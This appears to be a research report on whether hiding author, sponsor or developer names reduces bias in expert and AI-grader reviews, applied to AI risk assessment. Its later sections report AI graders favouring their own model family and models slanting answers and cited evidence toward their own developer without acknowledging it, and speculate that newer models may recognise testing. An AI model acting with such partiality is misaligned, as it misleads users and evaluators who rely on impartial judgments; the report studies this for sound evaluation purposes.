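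Results for gender are even less consistent. The ecology trial found no effect of blinding on the gap between men and women. Tomkins and colleagues found a disadvantage for papers with a female author, but it was statistically significant only when they pooled their result with those of earlier experiments. Even studies of prestige can disagree because they define it differently. For example, Tomkins and colleagues counted publications, while Uchida used a university ranking.

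### Whether blind ratings are more accurate

Uchida's trial is the best evidence on accuracy. It randomly assigned each of 657 submissions to two blind and two informed reviewers, with no bidding. Five years later, Uchida looked up what had become of the papers. A paper that ranked ten percentile points higher in reviewers' scores, blind or informed, ranked 2.6 points higher in citations on average. Blind scores predicted publication in prominent journals slightly better, but the difference could be due to chance. If the conference had used only blind scores, its accepted papers would have averaged at most about five fewer citations each, and possibly no fewer.

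Blinding shrank the gap in scores between students and more senior applicants by over 60%, and the gap between top-20 and lower-ranked institutions by about 30%. It had no measurable effect on the scores' accuracy.

Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, and their main flaw favours informed reviewers. If researchers cite famous colleagues partly because they are famous, a reviewer who sees a famous name can predict citations without judging the paper any better. Blind reviewers predicted citations equally well without this advantage, so they may have judged quality better. Acceptance could also have brought a paper more citations by giving it an audience, but Uchida compared papers just above and just below the cut-off and found little sign of that.

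A second trial reached much the same conclusion. Pleskac, Kyung and colleagues (2025), in *Blinded versus Unblinded Review*, studied 530 submissions to a conference on judgment and decision making, each with at least three blind and three informed reviews. Only 40% of the top-rated submissions under one system were also top-rated under the other. Much of that difference is noise rather than an effect of blinding. The conference had room for 108 talks, about a fifth of the submissions, so two random selections of that size would overlap by about 20%, and two blind panels would not have agreed perfectly either. Uchida estimates that switching to blind scores at the neuroscience conference would have displaced 30% of the papers that informed scores would have accepted, and that disagreement between individual reviewers accounts for about 25 of those 30 percentage points.

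Pleskac and colleagues found that reviewers who knew the authors' identities rated submissions higher when they had senior co-authors and lower when the first author was Asian rather than White. Male first authors had a slightly larger advantage under blind review. But according to the trial's supplement, *Single- vs. double-blind review*, the effects of blinding on the gaps by race, gender and seniority all lose statistical significance after correction for the number of comparisons.

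Blind ratings seemed somewhat better at predicting whether a submission would be published, and informed ratings somewhat better at predicting the impact of the journal, but the uncertainty was too large to say which was more accurate on either measure. Neither kind of rating predicted which talks the audience would judge best. However, that test included only the accepted talks, which were so few that the trial would probably have missed any correlation much weaker than 0.27. Even with all 530 submissions, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.2 or more between two correlations. These results make a large difference in accuracy unlikely, but a modest one in either direction remains possible.

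Both trials found that the choice of reviewers mattered more than whether they could see the names. "By far the strongest effect we saw was variability between reviewers," Pleskac told INFORMS in *Does Hiding Author Names Make Science Fairer?* (2025). In Uchida's trial, two reviewers' scores for the same paper correlated at 0.26 when both could see the names and 0.23 when neither could. Adding reviewers reduces this noise. If two reviewers' scores correlate at 0.38, as they did at the web search conference, the average scores of two separate groups of four reviewers would correlate at about 0.71. A company that hires a single external auditor doesn't get this benefit, whether or not the auditor knows the company's name.

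### What carries over to AI risk

Prestige probably affects ratings of AI risk too. It has affected the ratings of experts in finance, computing, surgery and ecology, and there is no obvious reason why people who judge AI systems would be different. There are few leading developers and every reviewer has heard of them, so the situation is closer to the experiment with the Nobel laureate than to ordinary journal review. If the pattern from ecology and grant review also held, hiding the developer's name would lead reviewers to rate admired developers' systems as more dangerous, while ratings of other systems would stay about the same. That would help if reviewers who know the developer's name are too lenient, but the peer-review trials can't establish whether they are.

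These trials also provide little evidence about the effect of bad reputations. Inoua was obscure but had given reviewers no reason for distrust. The way reviewers treated unknown economists doesn't show how much they would overreact to an AI developer with a record of broken promises.

The results on accuracy are harder to transfer. Names did not improve the neuroscience reviewers' predictions, even though the reviewers saw only a two-page summary and, in the error model, names are most useful when the evidence is thin. Uchida's analysis suggests this was because the submission already showed whatever made some papers better. Applicants from top-20 institutions later got more citations, about 33 per paper compared with 20 for those from lower-ranked institutions. But once Uchida took the blind scores into account, the institution's rank added essentially no further information about quality.

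A risk file may not be as self-contained as a paper. In the gpt-oss review, outsiders could check OpenAI's written method for gaps, but the value of the results also depended on the skill and effort of the people who did the retraining. A developer may also promise to monitor a model after release, and the file can't show whether it will. The peer-review findings are a reasonable guide when the evidence is test results that a reviewer can reproduce, but when the reviewer has to take claims on trust, hiding the developer's name could remove information that appears nowhere else.

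Uchida's test would also be difficult to repeat on risk reviews, because they have no equivalent of a citation count. If a reviewer puts the chance of a catastrophe at 2% and none happens, that outcome fits a true chance of 10% almost as well. Planted errors like Okike's would be easier to score, but they measure whether reviewers can find a known flaw, which is only part of estimating a risk.

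## Experts who do not know who is paying them

Journal referees rarely have money at stake in a paper, but reviewers of AI systems often work for the company whose system they are judging. Expert witnesses are a closer comparison. When a US state wants to keep a sex offender confined after a sentence ends, each side can pay a psychologist or psychiatrist to judge how dangerous the person is. Researchers have found that these experts tend to favour the side that hired them, a pattern known as the allegiance effect.

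### The same offenders, scored for opposite sides

Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) tested for this effect in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* by deceiving 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists. The researchers offered them free training in two common risk instruments, and in return the experts agreed to come back and score offenders' files for pay. One instrument, the PCL-R, is a checklist of psychopathic traits that leaves much to the scorer's judgment. The other, the Static-99, is a more standardised tool for estimating how likely a sex offender is to reoffend.

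Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that the experts returned about three weeks later and met a lawyer. He told half of them, chosen at random, that he worked for the prosecution, and the other half that he worked for the defence. He gave each group a 15-minute pep talk suited to that side, then left. Everyone scored the same three files from real past cases, and some scored a fourth, for $100 a file. Only four of the 108 experts guessed that the exercise was a sham.

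On the PCL-R, where a score of 30 or more is the usual danger zone, experts who thought they were working for the prosecution scored each of the three offenders about three points higher on average. Researchers often express such gaps as a standardised difference:

$$d = \frac{\text{prosecution average} - \text{defence average}}{\text{standard deviation within each side}}$$

The standard deviation measures how far individual experts' scores typically fall from their own side's average, so $d$ compares the gap between the sides with the disagreement within them. The largest $d$ in the experiment was 0.85. If scores follow a bell curve, the average prosecution expert gave a higher score than about 80% of the defence experts. If one expert were picked at random from each side, the prosecution expert would give the higher score about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if the side made no difference.

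Courts often hear one expert from each side, so the researchers also compared every possible pair. In 29% of pairs, the prosecution's expert scored the offender more than six points higher on the PCL-R. Ordinary variation between scorers would produce such a gap less than 3% of the time. The effect was weaker on the Static-99, which requires less judgment, and this suggests that allegiance matters more when an instrument leaves more to the scorer. If so, a reviewer's opinion on whether an AI model would help a novice build a weapon is more vulnerable to allegiance than a measured rate of successful attacks.

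Murrie cautioned that not every expert showed the bias, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*. But the experts were bad at recognising who was vulnerable to it. When the researchers asked, public-sector experts suspected private practitioners, and older experts suspected younger ones. A sincere assurance of independence from someone reviewing an AI system is therefore weak evidence.

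Records of real trials had already shown opposing experts giving different scores to the same offenders. Murrie and Boccaccini (2014) explain in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations* that those records cannot show whether lawyers hire experts who already lean their way or experts start to lean after being hired. The experiment separated these explanations by assigning experts to sides at random, so each group should have started with about the same mix of harsh and lenient scorers. A consistent gap between the groups' scores must then come mostly from what happened after the assignment.

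Most other studies lack this advantage because they use real cases, as *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* points out. For example, *The Potential of Blind Collaborative Justice* (Wong, Aharoni and colleagues, 2015) describes a comparison in which radiologists working for plaintiffs found signs of asbestos exposure on chest X-rays far more often than radiologists who read the X-rays blind. But the plaintiffs had chosen their radiologists, so allegiance may explain only part of the difference. Similarly, an AI developer that hires its own auditor could pick a lenient one who then becomes more lenient. Hiding the developer's name from the auditor would not prevent the developer from choosing a lenient auditor in the first place.

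Murrie's experiment had no group of experts who were unaware which side had hired them, so it can't show whether the prosecution's experts scored too high, the defence's scored too low, or both. It also can't show whether blinded experts would have been more accurate. In court, opposing biases at least show up as disagreement between experts. When an AI developer hires the only expert, an equally large shift towards leniency could go unnoticed.

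### Weaker effects in later experiments

Other experiments have had less consistent results. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (Otzipka and Volbert, 2026), 159 people with some training in assessing witnesses' credibility judged an ambiguous allegation of child sexual abuse. More than half were still students. Each read a letter and the summary of a phone call from a client, who was the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court.

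The groups' ratings of the allegation's credibility did not differ significantly. Among participants who used the standard method of assessment, the ratings fell in the expected order, averaging 27.6 out of 100 for the victim's lawyer, 24.2 for the court and 21.5 for the defence. Participants working for the defence also emphasised evidence against the allegation somewhat more than those working for the victim's lawyer did. Otzipka and Volbert mention two earlier sets of experiments that used the same letters from opposing sides. Only one set produced an allegiance effect.

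The amount of contact with the client may explain some of this inconsistency. Murrie's experts met a lawyer in person and thought they were doing real paid work, while the German participants only read about a fictional client. An evaluator who works in an AI company's offices would have far more contact with the client than either group did.

Otzipka and Volbert also tested a possible remedy. Half the participants listed the evidence in a table and marked how well each item fitted three competing explanations. This did not significantly change their ratings or which evidence they emphasised. Asking experts to reason more systematically may therefore be a poor substitute for hiding the client, although the participants showed so little bias that there was little room for improvement.

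### How blind expertise works

*Blind Expertise* (Robertson, 2010) proposed a way to keep expert witnesses in civil lawsuits, particularly medical malpractice cases, from knowing which side is hiring them. *Expert Mining and Required Disclosure* (Gelbach, 2014) and the Civil Jury Project's *Blinded Experts* describe the steps. A lawyer for either side sends an intermediary the question, the case file, the qualifications the expert should have and the hourly rate offered. The intermediary finds a suitable expert who is willing to testify for either side, for example by drawing at random from a list of screened candidates.

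The expert reads the file and writes an opinion without knowing which side asked for it. The intermediary passes the opinion to the lawyer, who decides whether to use it. If the lawyer does, the intermediary reveals the expert's name. The lawyer can then hire the expert to testify and help the expert prepare as usual. The main opinion is already in writing by then, so the lawyer has less opportunity to influence it.

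The client still supplies the file, which can contain hints about the answer it wants. Wong and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers showed fingerprint examiners prints the examiners had previously matched, and suggested that the matches were known to be false. Most of the verdicts changed to "no match". An intermediary might remove such hints from a case file, but an AI developer writes its risk documents to argue that the system is acceptably safe, so removing everything that hints at the desired answer would leave hardly anything.

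Blind expertise also requires two opposing sides. An expert who doesn't know whether the plaintiff or the defendant is paying can't tell which answer would please the client. In AI, a reviewer can usually guess that the sponsor wants the system found safe, whoever built it. Blinding would remove the pressure to please the sponsor only if reviewers were unsure what the sponsor wanted, perhaps because the same intermediary also sent them work from regulators, insurers and people suing AI companies.

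### What happens to unwelcome opinions

In Robertson's scheme, a client who dislikes a blind opinion can keep it secret and hire an ordinary expert instead. US rules already let clients keep most non-testifying experts' opinions secret, and Robertson kept that protection so that trying a blind expert would carry little risk. But without a further rule, a client could ask one blind expert after another until one gave a helpful answer.

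Gelbach calls this expert mining and gives an example in which a defendant's soil is contaminated and each expert runs an independent test that misses contamination 25% of the time. The chance that at least one expert reports clean soil rises from 25% with one expert to 76% with five and 94% with ten.

Under Robertson's proposed conditional-disclosure rule, a client who uses a blind opinion in court must disclose every other blind opinion they obtained on the same question, but a client who uses none can keep them all secret. The Civil Jury Project describes a stricter version, in which a client can't request another blind opinion and the intermediary provides an affidavit that it consulted only one expert.

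Gelbach replies that disclosure would make expert mining less attractive but would not always prevent it, because two conflicting opinions need not cancel out. Suppose experts wrongly report contamination in 5% of clean samples and miss it in 20% of contaminated ones. A judge who starts out thinking that contamination is as likely as not hears one expert report it and another report none. The probability that the soil is clean is then

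$$\frac{0.05\times0.95}{0.05\times0.95+0.80\times0.20}\approx 0.23.$$

Contamination is now 77% likely, so a plaintiff whose first opinion was unhelpful could still gain by buying a second and disclosing both. An AI developer would be in the same position if reviewers raised false alarms more often than they missed real dangers. If we swap the two error rates, a system that receives one alarm and one all-clear has a 77% chance of being safe.

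Robertson answers in *The Problem of Biased Experts, and Blinding as a Solution* that experts rarely have known error rates like these. A client who gets an unfavorable blind opinion will usually do better to hide it and hire an ordinary expert than to show the court two blind experts who disagree. He also thinks mining matters less than hand-picking, because lawyers can often predict an expert's opinion from past cases. Among doctors who frequently testified about neurological birth injuries, only 21% came close to dividing their work evenly between plaintiffs and defendants.

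Robertson and Gelbach agree that mining would not mislead a court that saw every blind opinion. Gelbach also considers excluding evidence from any expert after the first, but isn't sure this would be an improvement. The first expert may have written a poor report, and additional opinions can help a court as long as it knows about all of them.

For AI, the bigger problem is that a developer can still hide a bad blind review by publishing none. In a lawsuit, the other side can hire its own blind expert and show the result to the court. Private critics of an unreleased AI model usually can't do this, because they need the developer to give them access. Conditional disclosure would stop a developer from publishing only the best of several blind reviews, but it would not reveal that a developer had received one bad review and published nothing.

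### Whether people believe blind experts

Clients have little reason to pay for a blind opinion unless it is more convincing than an ordinary one. In *The Effect of Blinded Experts on Juror Verdicts*, Robertson and Yokum (2012) showed 275 mock jurors an online video of a staged malpractice trial with a medical expert on each side. They randomly presented one of the experts, or neither, as blind.

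When neither expert was blind, 46% of jurors found the doctor negligent. A blind expert doubled the odds of a verdict for the side that called them. Starting from 46%, that would raise findings of negligence to about 63% if the blind expert testified for the patient, or lower them to about 30% if the expert testified for the doctor. Having a blind expert also changed the damages jurors awarded by more than $100,000.

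The experiment measured how persuasive blind experts were, not whether they were right more often. Robertson and Yokum had written negligent care into the case, so a blind expert for the doctor made the wrong verdict more likely. Calling an AI safety review blind could similarly make it more convincing, even if the reviewer had poor evidence. The label could also be worth a lot of money. The Civil Jury Project, whose account of blind experts reads like an advertisement, values one at about $175,000 in a half-million-dollar case.

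### Testing blind experts on a question with a right answer

Wong and colleagues, at the research organisation RAND, tested whether blinding makes experts more accurate. They recruited 580 people through nine professional scientific societies. More than half of the participants had served as expert witnesses. The participants read about a theft from a company building where facial recognition software had placed the defendant in the stairwell. About 10% of the people in the building had used the stairwell. The software correctly identified 99% of those people but wrongly placed 11% of everyone else there. The researchers asked participants how likely it was that the defendant had used the stairwell.

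The answer is 50%, because out of 1,000 people, the software would flag 99 of the 100 who used the stairwell and 99 of the 900 who did not. Wong and colleagues randomly assigned participants to three groups. One was told that the prosecution had hired them, one was told that the defence had, and one was not told who had hired them. About half of the participants also learned before answering that a panel of 12 scientists had unanimously answered 50%. The table shows how far participants' answers were from 50% on average, in percentage points.

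| Hired by | Without the panel's answer | With the panel's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Defence | 32.6 | 28.3 |
| Not told | 33.6 | 28.9 |
| Prosecution | 34.8 | 33.3 |

The prosecution's experts made the largest errors and the defence's the smallest, but differences at least this large would occur about 9% of the time if the side had no effect. Blind experts were about as accurate as the defence's, and their advantage of about 2.8 points over the prosecution's could also be due to chance. Wong and colleagues suggest that the defence's experts did relatively well because they had a reason to question evidence against their client. A reviewer who wants to find fault with an AI system might have a similar advantage over one who doesn't know what the sponsor wants.

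Participants who knew the panel's answer beforehand were about 3.5 points more accurate. Those who saw it only after answering could revise, and their average error fell from 33.7 to 27.7 points. These are small improvements for people who had just read the correct answer. When Wong and colleagues excluded 98 participants who might have misunderstood the question, the advantage of knowing the answer beforehand disappeared, though people who revised their answers still improved by about 5.7 points.

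The way RAND measured error could have hidden an allegiance effect. Answers of 10% and 90% are both 40 points from the truth, but they favour opposite sides. The most common answer without the panel's help was 10%, and about 30% of participants gave answers between roughly 85% and 100%. If working for the prosecution had moved people from low answers to high ones, their average error would barely have changed. Wong and colleagues compared the sizes of the errors on each side but not their direction.

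They also note that participants never met a lawyer and that the sample may have been too small to detect a modest benefit. The question had a correct answer that anyone could calculate, unlike many questions courts ask experts. We expect allegiance to affect answers to such a question less than it affects PCL-R scores, so the result is weak evidence against blinding in AI reviews that depend mostly on judgment.

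Choosing the right experts seems to have mattered much more. The 12 panellists were RAND employees with doctorates in fields where people should know this kind of probability. Ten got the right answer on their own, and the other two did so after the panel exchanged explanations anonymously. Only 12% of the survey participants who answered without the panel's help were right. Those who had worked as expert witnesses did nearly six points worse on average than those who hadn't.

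### Commercial panels that hide the sponsor

A company called SciPinion already sells expert reviews that hide the sponsor's identity. Most are meant to inform regulation, including of pesticides. The company says in *Engineered for Objectivity* that its experts don't know who the sponsor or the other experts are, and that the sponsor doesn't know who the experts are. A quantitative model selects the panel, and in one review it chose 14 people from 1,491 applicants. The experts answer questions independently, debate the combined results online under labels such as "Expert 1", and can then revise their answers.

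The sponsor may write the questions and assemble the documents. SciPinion offers an outside editor to check the questions for leading language, but this is optional. An anonymous sponsor can therefore still influence the panel by choosing what to show it, as a lawyer could in Robertson's scheme. Experts reviewing a pesticide may also be able to guess who is paying if only one or two companies make it.

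SciPinion's evidence that its method works comes from the company itself. The company reports that two independent panels gave similar answers to 18 questions about the same materials. This suggests that the results don't depend too much on who is on the panel, but two panels could also agree because the same documents misled both. SciPinion also quotes a report in which, it says, the US Environmental Protection Agency acknowledged that SciPinion's process matches or exceeds the agency's own pesticide panel on every point of comparison. The points listed include speed, the number of applicants and the format of meetings, but not whether either panel's conclusions were correct. The company cites no independent test of its panels' accuracy.

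SciPinion still has a conflict of interest when it hides sponsors from the experts, because it knows which sponsors are paying for the panels and presumably wants them to return. The Civil Jury Project's intermediary would try to reduce this problem by serving a balance of plaintiffs' and defence lawyers. An intermediary for AI reviews could not do the same if all its clients were developers.

### When a sponsor's name creates distrust

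Naming a sponsor can also make people too sceptical. In 2012, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues tested how doctors respond to a drug trial's funding source. NEJM Clinician reports that 269 of the 503 internists they approached took part, and each read summaries of three trials of imaginary drugs. The researchers randomly varied how rigorous each trial was and whether its summary named a drug company, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), or no one as the funder.

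The doctors distinguished well between strong and weak methods. But Medical Xpress' *Physicians much less willing to prescribe drugs tested in pharmaceutical-industry funded trials* (2012) reports that they were only about half as willing to prescribe a drug after a company-funded trial as after an NIH-funded one, however rigorous the trial was. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Clinical Research* (2012) reports that this worried the researchers, who thought a trial's credibility should depend mainly on its rigour.

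Some of this distrust may be justified. The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* points out that readers often can't tell whether a company has withheld data or left negative trials unpublished. If companies do this more often than other funders, it makes sense to discount their results, though it's unclear by how much. NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) defends the doctors on similar grounds, adding that a company might replace a trial's main outcome with one that looks better. An expert reviewing an AI developer's own test results has the same problem, because they may not know which tests the developer left out. The reviewer therefore needs to know that the results came from the system's developer, but not necessarily the developer's name.

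Two later experiments found little or no such distrust. Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014), in *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, gave 354 French general practitioners one summary each of a real company-funded trial. Confidence in the conclusions was 0.2 points out of 10 higher when the summary named the company, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment could reliably detect only a fairly large effect. Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, found that 395 Dutch psychiatrists gave an invented trial nearly the same credibility whether or not the summary disclosed company funding. Yet they strongly agreed, averaging 8 out of 10, that drug companies can influence results.

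Unlike the French and Dutch doctors, the American doctors knew that the study was about funding. They also each read three summaries with different funding disclosures instead of just one, so the differences were easy to notice. An AI developer's bad reputation might likewise count against it more when reviewers compare several companies' systems than when they judge one system alone.

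## What naming the developer does to judgments of AI systems

None of the referees, expert witnesses or doctors in these trials was judging an AI system. Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which experts judged an AI system's safety or risk with the developer's name shown, hidden or swapped. A direct test would be easy to design. Researchers could give experts the same safety evidence about one system, tell some that the system came from an admired developer, tell others that it came from a distrusted one, tell the rest nothing about the developer, and compare the risk estimates.

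The closest experiments on people had students or members of the public judge something other than risk. There is far more evidence on AI models that grade other models' work. This evidence matters in its own right because evaluators already use such graders, and some researchers propose using simulated panels of AI "experts" to estimate risk.

### Experiments on people

Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, had 403 American adults debate a chatbot for three rounds. Some participants read that the chatbot was DiscoveryAI, from a new American company, and others that it was ZhengheAI, from a new Chinese one. Both groups were really debating OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was instructed to argue against whatever the participant believed about government surveillance or social media. Participants moved about 10 points towards the chatbot's position on a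 100-point scale. The chatbot's supposed nationality made no detectable difference to the shift, and the trial was large enough to rule out all but a small effect.

The label did affect trust before the debate began. Participants expected the "Chinese" model to be less caring and honest (a standardised difference of 0.26) but just as competent. If experts reacted the same way, a developer's name would matter most for claims they had to take on trust. But experts may well react differently, because estimating the chance of a catastrophe is a very different task from changing one's mind about social media, and the invented companies had no track record.

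Other studies are less directly relevant. *Users Favor LLM-Generated Content—Until They Know It's AI* (2025) found that people's preference for AI-written answers shrank once they knew which answers came from AI, but the labels identified answers only as AI or human, without naming a developer. Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho (2025), in *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, varied descriptions of AI companies without using real developers' names and found that transparency and benevolence raised public trust more than technical performance did. In *Human-AI Interaction* (2026), 24 students compared answers from Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini knowing which was which. There was no blind group, so the comparison can't show how the names affected the students' judgments.

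*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who estimated how much harm different kinds of AI risk would cause over five years. They were not judging any particular company's system, so there was no developer's name to hide.

### How AI graders respond to a name

In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude each write short blog posts for the same ten titles, then pick the best post for each title. Without labels, Claude chose its own posts 47% of the time. This rose to 60% when each post was labeled with the model that wrote it, and fell to 18% when Claude's posts were labeled as Gemini's. Across all three graders, false labels changed the share of votes by up to 50 percentage points, but changed ratings of coherence, informativeness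 and conciseness by at most 12 points out of 100. The votes probably moved more because a small change in score can change which post comes first.

Much of this was reputational bias rather than self-preference, a model's tendency to rate its own work too highly. Gemini chose its own posts 45% of the time without labels but only 11% with them. The experiment used just 30 posts, so the direction of these effects is more reliable than their size.

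When a model grades work labelled with its own real name, it is hard to tell whether the score reflects the name's reputation or the fact that the work is labelled as the grader's own. Chae, Kim and colleagues avoided this problem in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) by labelling work only as the grader's own or as another model's. Ten models each picked sets of 20 story ingredients from a list of 200, then scored the sets from 1 to 7. The researchers paired sets that a grader had scored about equally without labels, and showed each set under both labels, one of which was false. On average, the same set scored 0.43 points higher when labelled as the grader's own than when labelled as another model's, regardless of which model had chosen it. Compared with their scores without labels, six of the ten graders gave higher scores to work labelled as their own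 and lower scores to work labelled as another model's. Most of the others' scores shifted in only one direction.

When Chae and colleagues repeated the test with research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12. A sponsor therefore can't assume that a label that improves overall judgments of a system would also make it look safer.

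When the grader is itself a model, its judgments can also depend on which model it is told it is. Operators often include this in the instructions before a task. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), a version of ChatGPT favoured GPT over Claude on 91% of items when those instructions gave its true identity, and on fewer than 1% when they gave a false one. The items measured attitudes to the models rather than the quality of particular pieces of work.

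Some label effects are small on average but large for individual documents. Popov (*Same Text, Different Filename*, 2026) submitted four texts written without AI to three AI graders, which scored the writing from 0 to 10. Only the filename changed, for example from "Document" to "Document_from_Claude", and each grader scored each version 152 times. Naming the grader's own family (models from the same developer) instead of a rival raised Gemini's scores by 0.05 points on average and lowered GPT's by 0.04 and Claude's by 0.10. But Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored a book excerpt 0.56 points lower under its own family's name than under a rival's, and a sample exam answer 0.75 points higher. An evaluator who checked only the average could miss the bias.

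The effect of the name also varied with how the text reached the grader. In a side check with the exam answer, putting "Claude" in the filename raised the score Claude gave by 0.69 points when the text was in the prompt, but lowered it by 0.28 points when Claude opened an uploaded file. The two runs also used different software.

Graders also differ in which names they trust. In a small test in September 2026, three models decided whether to accept some Python code or test it first, and only the name of the AI system said to have submitted the code varied. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b became more cautious when given any name, but least so for OpenAI's models. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B accepted code most readily under Anthropic's names and least readily under Alibaba's own. Translating the instructions from English into Polish reversed Qwen's reaction to a made-up name. The test used 63 pieces of code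 and gave the models no time to reason, so it is weak evidence about any one grader, but it suggests that correcting for a single known ranking of reputations would not work.

### Bias that remains without the name

A grader may favour a text because of features such as its wording, formatting or way of reasoning, even when they don't make it better. It helps to think of a score as the sum of three parts:

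$$\text{score} = \text{quality} + \text{label bias} + \text{style bias}.$$

Label bias comes from the name attached to a text, and style bias from the text itself. Swapping names on the same text measures only label bias. Hiding the names removes label bias but leaves style bias in place. (The two can interact, as Popov's results for individual documents show, so the sum is a simplification.)

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, measured what remains after blinding. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba each answered 620 medical questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing who had written them. A model might rank its own answer first because it really is the best, so the researchers compared graders' rankings of the same answer:

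$$D = \text{average rank from the other seven graders} - \text{rank from its own grader}.$$

Rank 1 is the best, so $D$ is positive when a model ranks its own answer higher than the other models do. $D$ averaged 1.22 places and was positive for all eight models, ranging from 0.32 for the smaller Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The average somewhat overstates how far a typical grader moves its own answer, because moving that answer up also pushes the other seven down. If all eight graders did this equally, each would need to move its own answer up by only about 1.07 places to produce a gap of 1.22.

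A simple count of wins would have missed some of this bias. The larger Qwen model ranked its own answers above only 30% of its competitors, but the other graders ranked them even lower.

For 200 of the questions, Ansari and colleagues also showed the graders each answer's author. The average gap fell from 1.24 places to 1.15, a drop of about 8% (0.094 places before rounding). Hiding names therefore did not reduce self-preference here and may have slightly increased it.

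This is consistent with the large label effects that Saraf and colleagues found. If the name "Claude" moved an answer up one place in every grader's ranking, both terms in $D$ would fall by one and the gap between them would stay the same. A reputation that all graders share therefore does not change $D$, however much it changes the final ranking.

The measure also treats the other seven graders as the standard, and they could be wrong. Ansari and colleagues had not finished comparing the rankings with doctors' judgments. An earlier study, *Play Favorites*, used expert annotations to separate bias from quality and still found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own model families, according to *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026).

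Popov's second experiment measured both kinds of bias in the same graders. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google wrote 90 texts, and one grader from each company scored them under eight filenames. The table's first results column shows how much higher each grader scored its own family's texts under a neutral filename than expected, given the grader's strictness and the texts' quality. The second shows how much higher the grader scored those texts when the filename named its own family rather than a rival.

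| Grader | Own family's text, neutral filename | Own family's name on that text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +0.34 | +0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.28 | +0.02 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | +0.55 | +0.16 |

The text affected all three graders' judgments more than the name did. The label's small effect on Claude's judgments could be due to chance. Claude also marked down texts from its own model family, unlike in the medical rankings, so the direction of style bias seems to depend on the model and the task.

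If style causes most of the blind bias, removing style should remove most of the bias. The story ingredients used by Chae and colleagues allow a rough test, because each ingredient was a sentence that the graders had not written. About half the time, a simple classifier could still identify which of the ten models had chosen a set, so the choices were distinctive. Most graders scored their own sets higher when blind. This difference disappeared after the researchers accounted for the quality of the sets and the strictness of the graders, and excluded two graders that gave almost everything the same scores. With those two included, a difference of 0.18 points remained.

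Style bias may affect safety verdicts less than it affects rankings of prose. *AURA-Eval* (2026), which tests how AI agents act when a task carries risks, used a panel of three AI graders to label the agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe. For each of four models from the graders' companies, the researchers replaced the grader from the model's own company with one from DeepSeek and relabelled 250 samples. The share labelled safe changed by at most 2.0 percentage points, and all four changes could be due to chance. This is reassuring, but the other two graders stayed the same, which would have limited the influence of one biased grader.

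### When the question is about the company

The developer's name can't be hidden when the grader has to judge the developer's conduct. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, using 25 prompts. Other AI models then scored how favourable the replies were. After adjusting for how positive each model was in general and how bad each story was, the researchers found that models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI were more favourable to their own developer. On a scale where 1 would mean entirely favourable replies about the model's own company and entirely unfavourable ones about the others, the effect ranged from 0.04 for OpenAI to 0.15 for xAI. Models from Alibaba, Meta and Google showed no such bias.

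The graders in that experiment did not know which company's model had written a reply, and they did not favour their own company's models. They scored how favourable a reply was to a company rather than how good it was, which may have left little room for style bias. For each of the four companies whose models showed partiality, the newest model was the least partial. Newer models may be fairer, or they may be better at recognising when they are being tested.

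A company's name can also influence a forecast to which it is irrelevant. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) mentioned a possible investment in an AI company, then asked models for the probability that the AI bubble would burst within five years. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic than when it was a competitor. OpenAI's models showed no such difference, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google. Some models took the question to be about the company itself, which would make the name relevant. But Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 also favoured Anthropic in a second test, which asked whether any company would reach human-level AI using language models and included the name only as a tag on a quoted tweet.

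In its reasoning about the bubble, Claude often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely acknowledged that this had affected the estimate. The bias can also affect which evidence a model cites. In one test, a user asked Claude Fable 5 for research on whether to take a better-paid but less interesting job. When the offer came from Anthropic, 50% of replies cited a paper on how employees can reshape their jobs, compared with only 15% when the user would be leaving Anthropic. An AI grader summarising a risk file could be selective in the same way, even if every sentence of its summary were accurate. Betley and colleagues developed most of their tests on Claude, so their results aren't a fair ranking of developers.

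### Choosing and blinding AI graders

Removing names takes little effort and is more reliable than asking a grader to ignore them. Betley and colleagues gave two coding agents a spreadsheet with four answers to each question, all from the same model but randomly labelled with different models' names. An unbiased grader would choose each name 25% of the time. On mathematical proofs, Anthropic's Claude Code chose answers labelled Claude Opus 3 in 37% of cases and those labelled GPT-4o in 26%. OpenAI's Codex favoured the GPT-4o label on general questions but not on proofs. Telling the agents to load only the columns suitable for a fair assessment removed the bias on general questions for Claude Code but not for Codex. Telling them to load only the questions and answers removed it for both. An evaluator can get the same protection by deleting the names from the text, filenames and metadata before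 grading.

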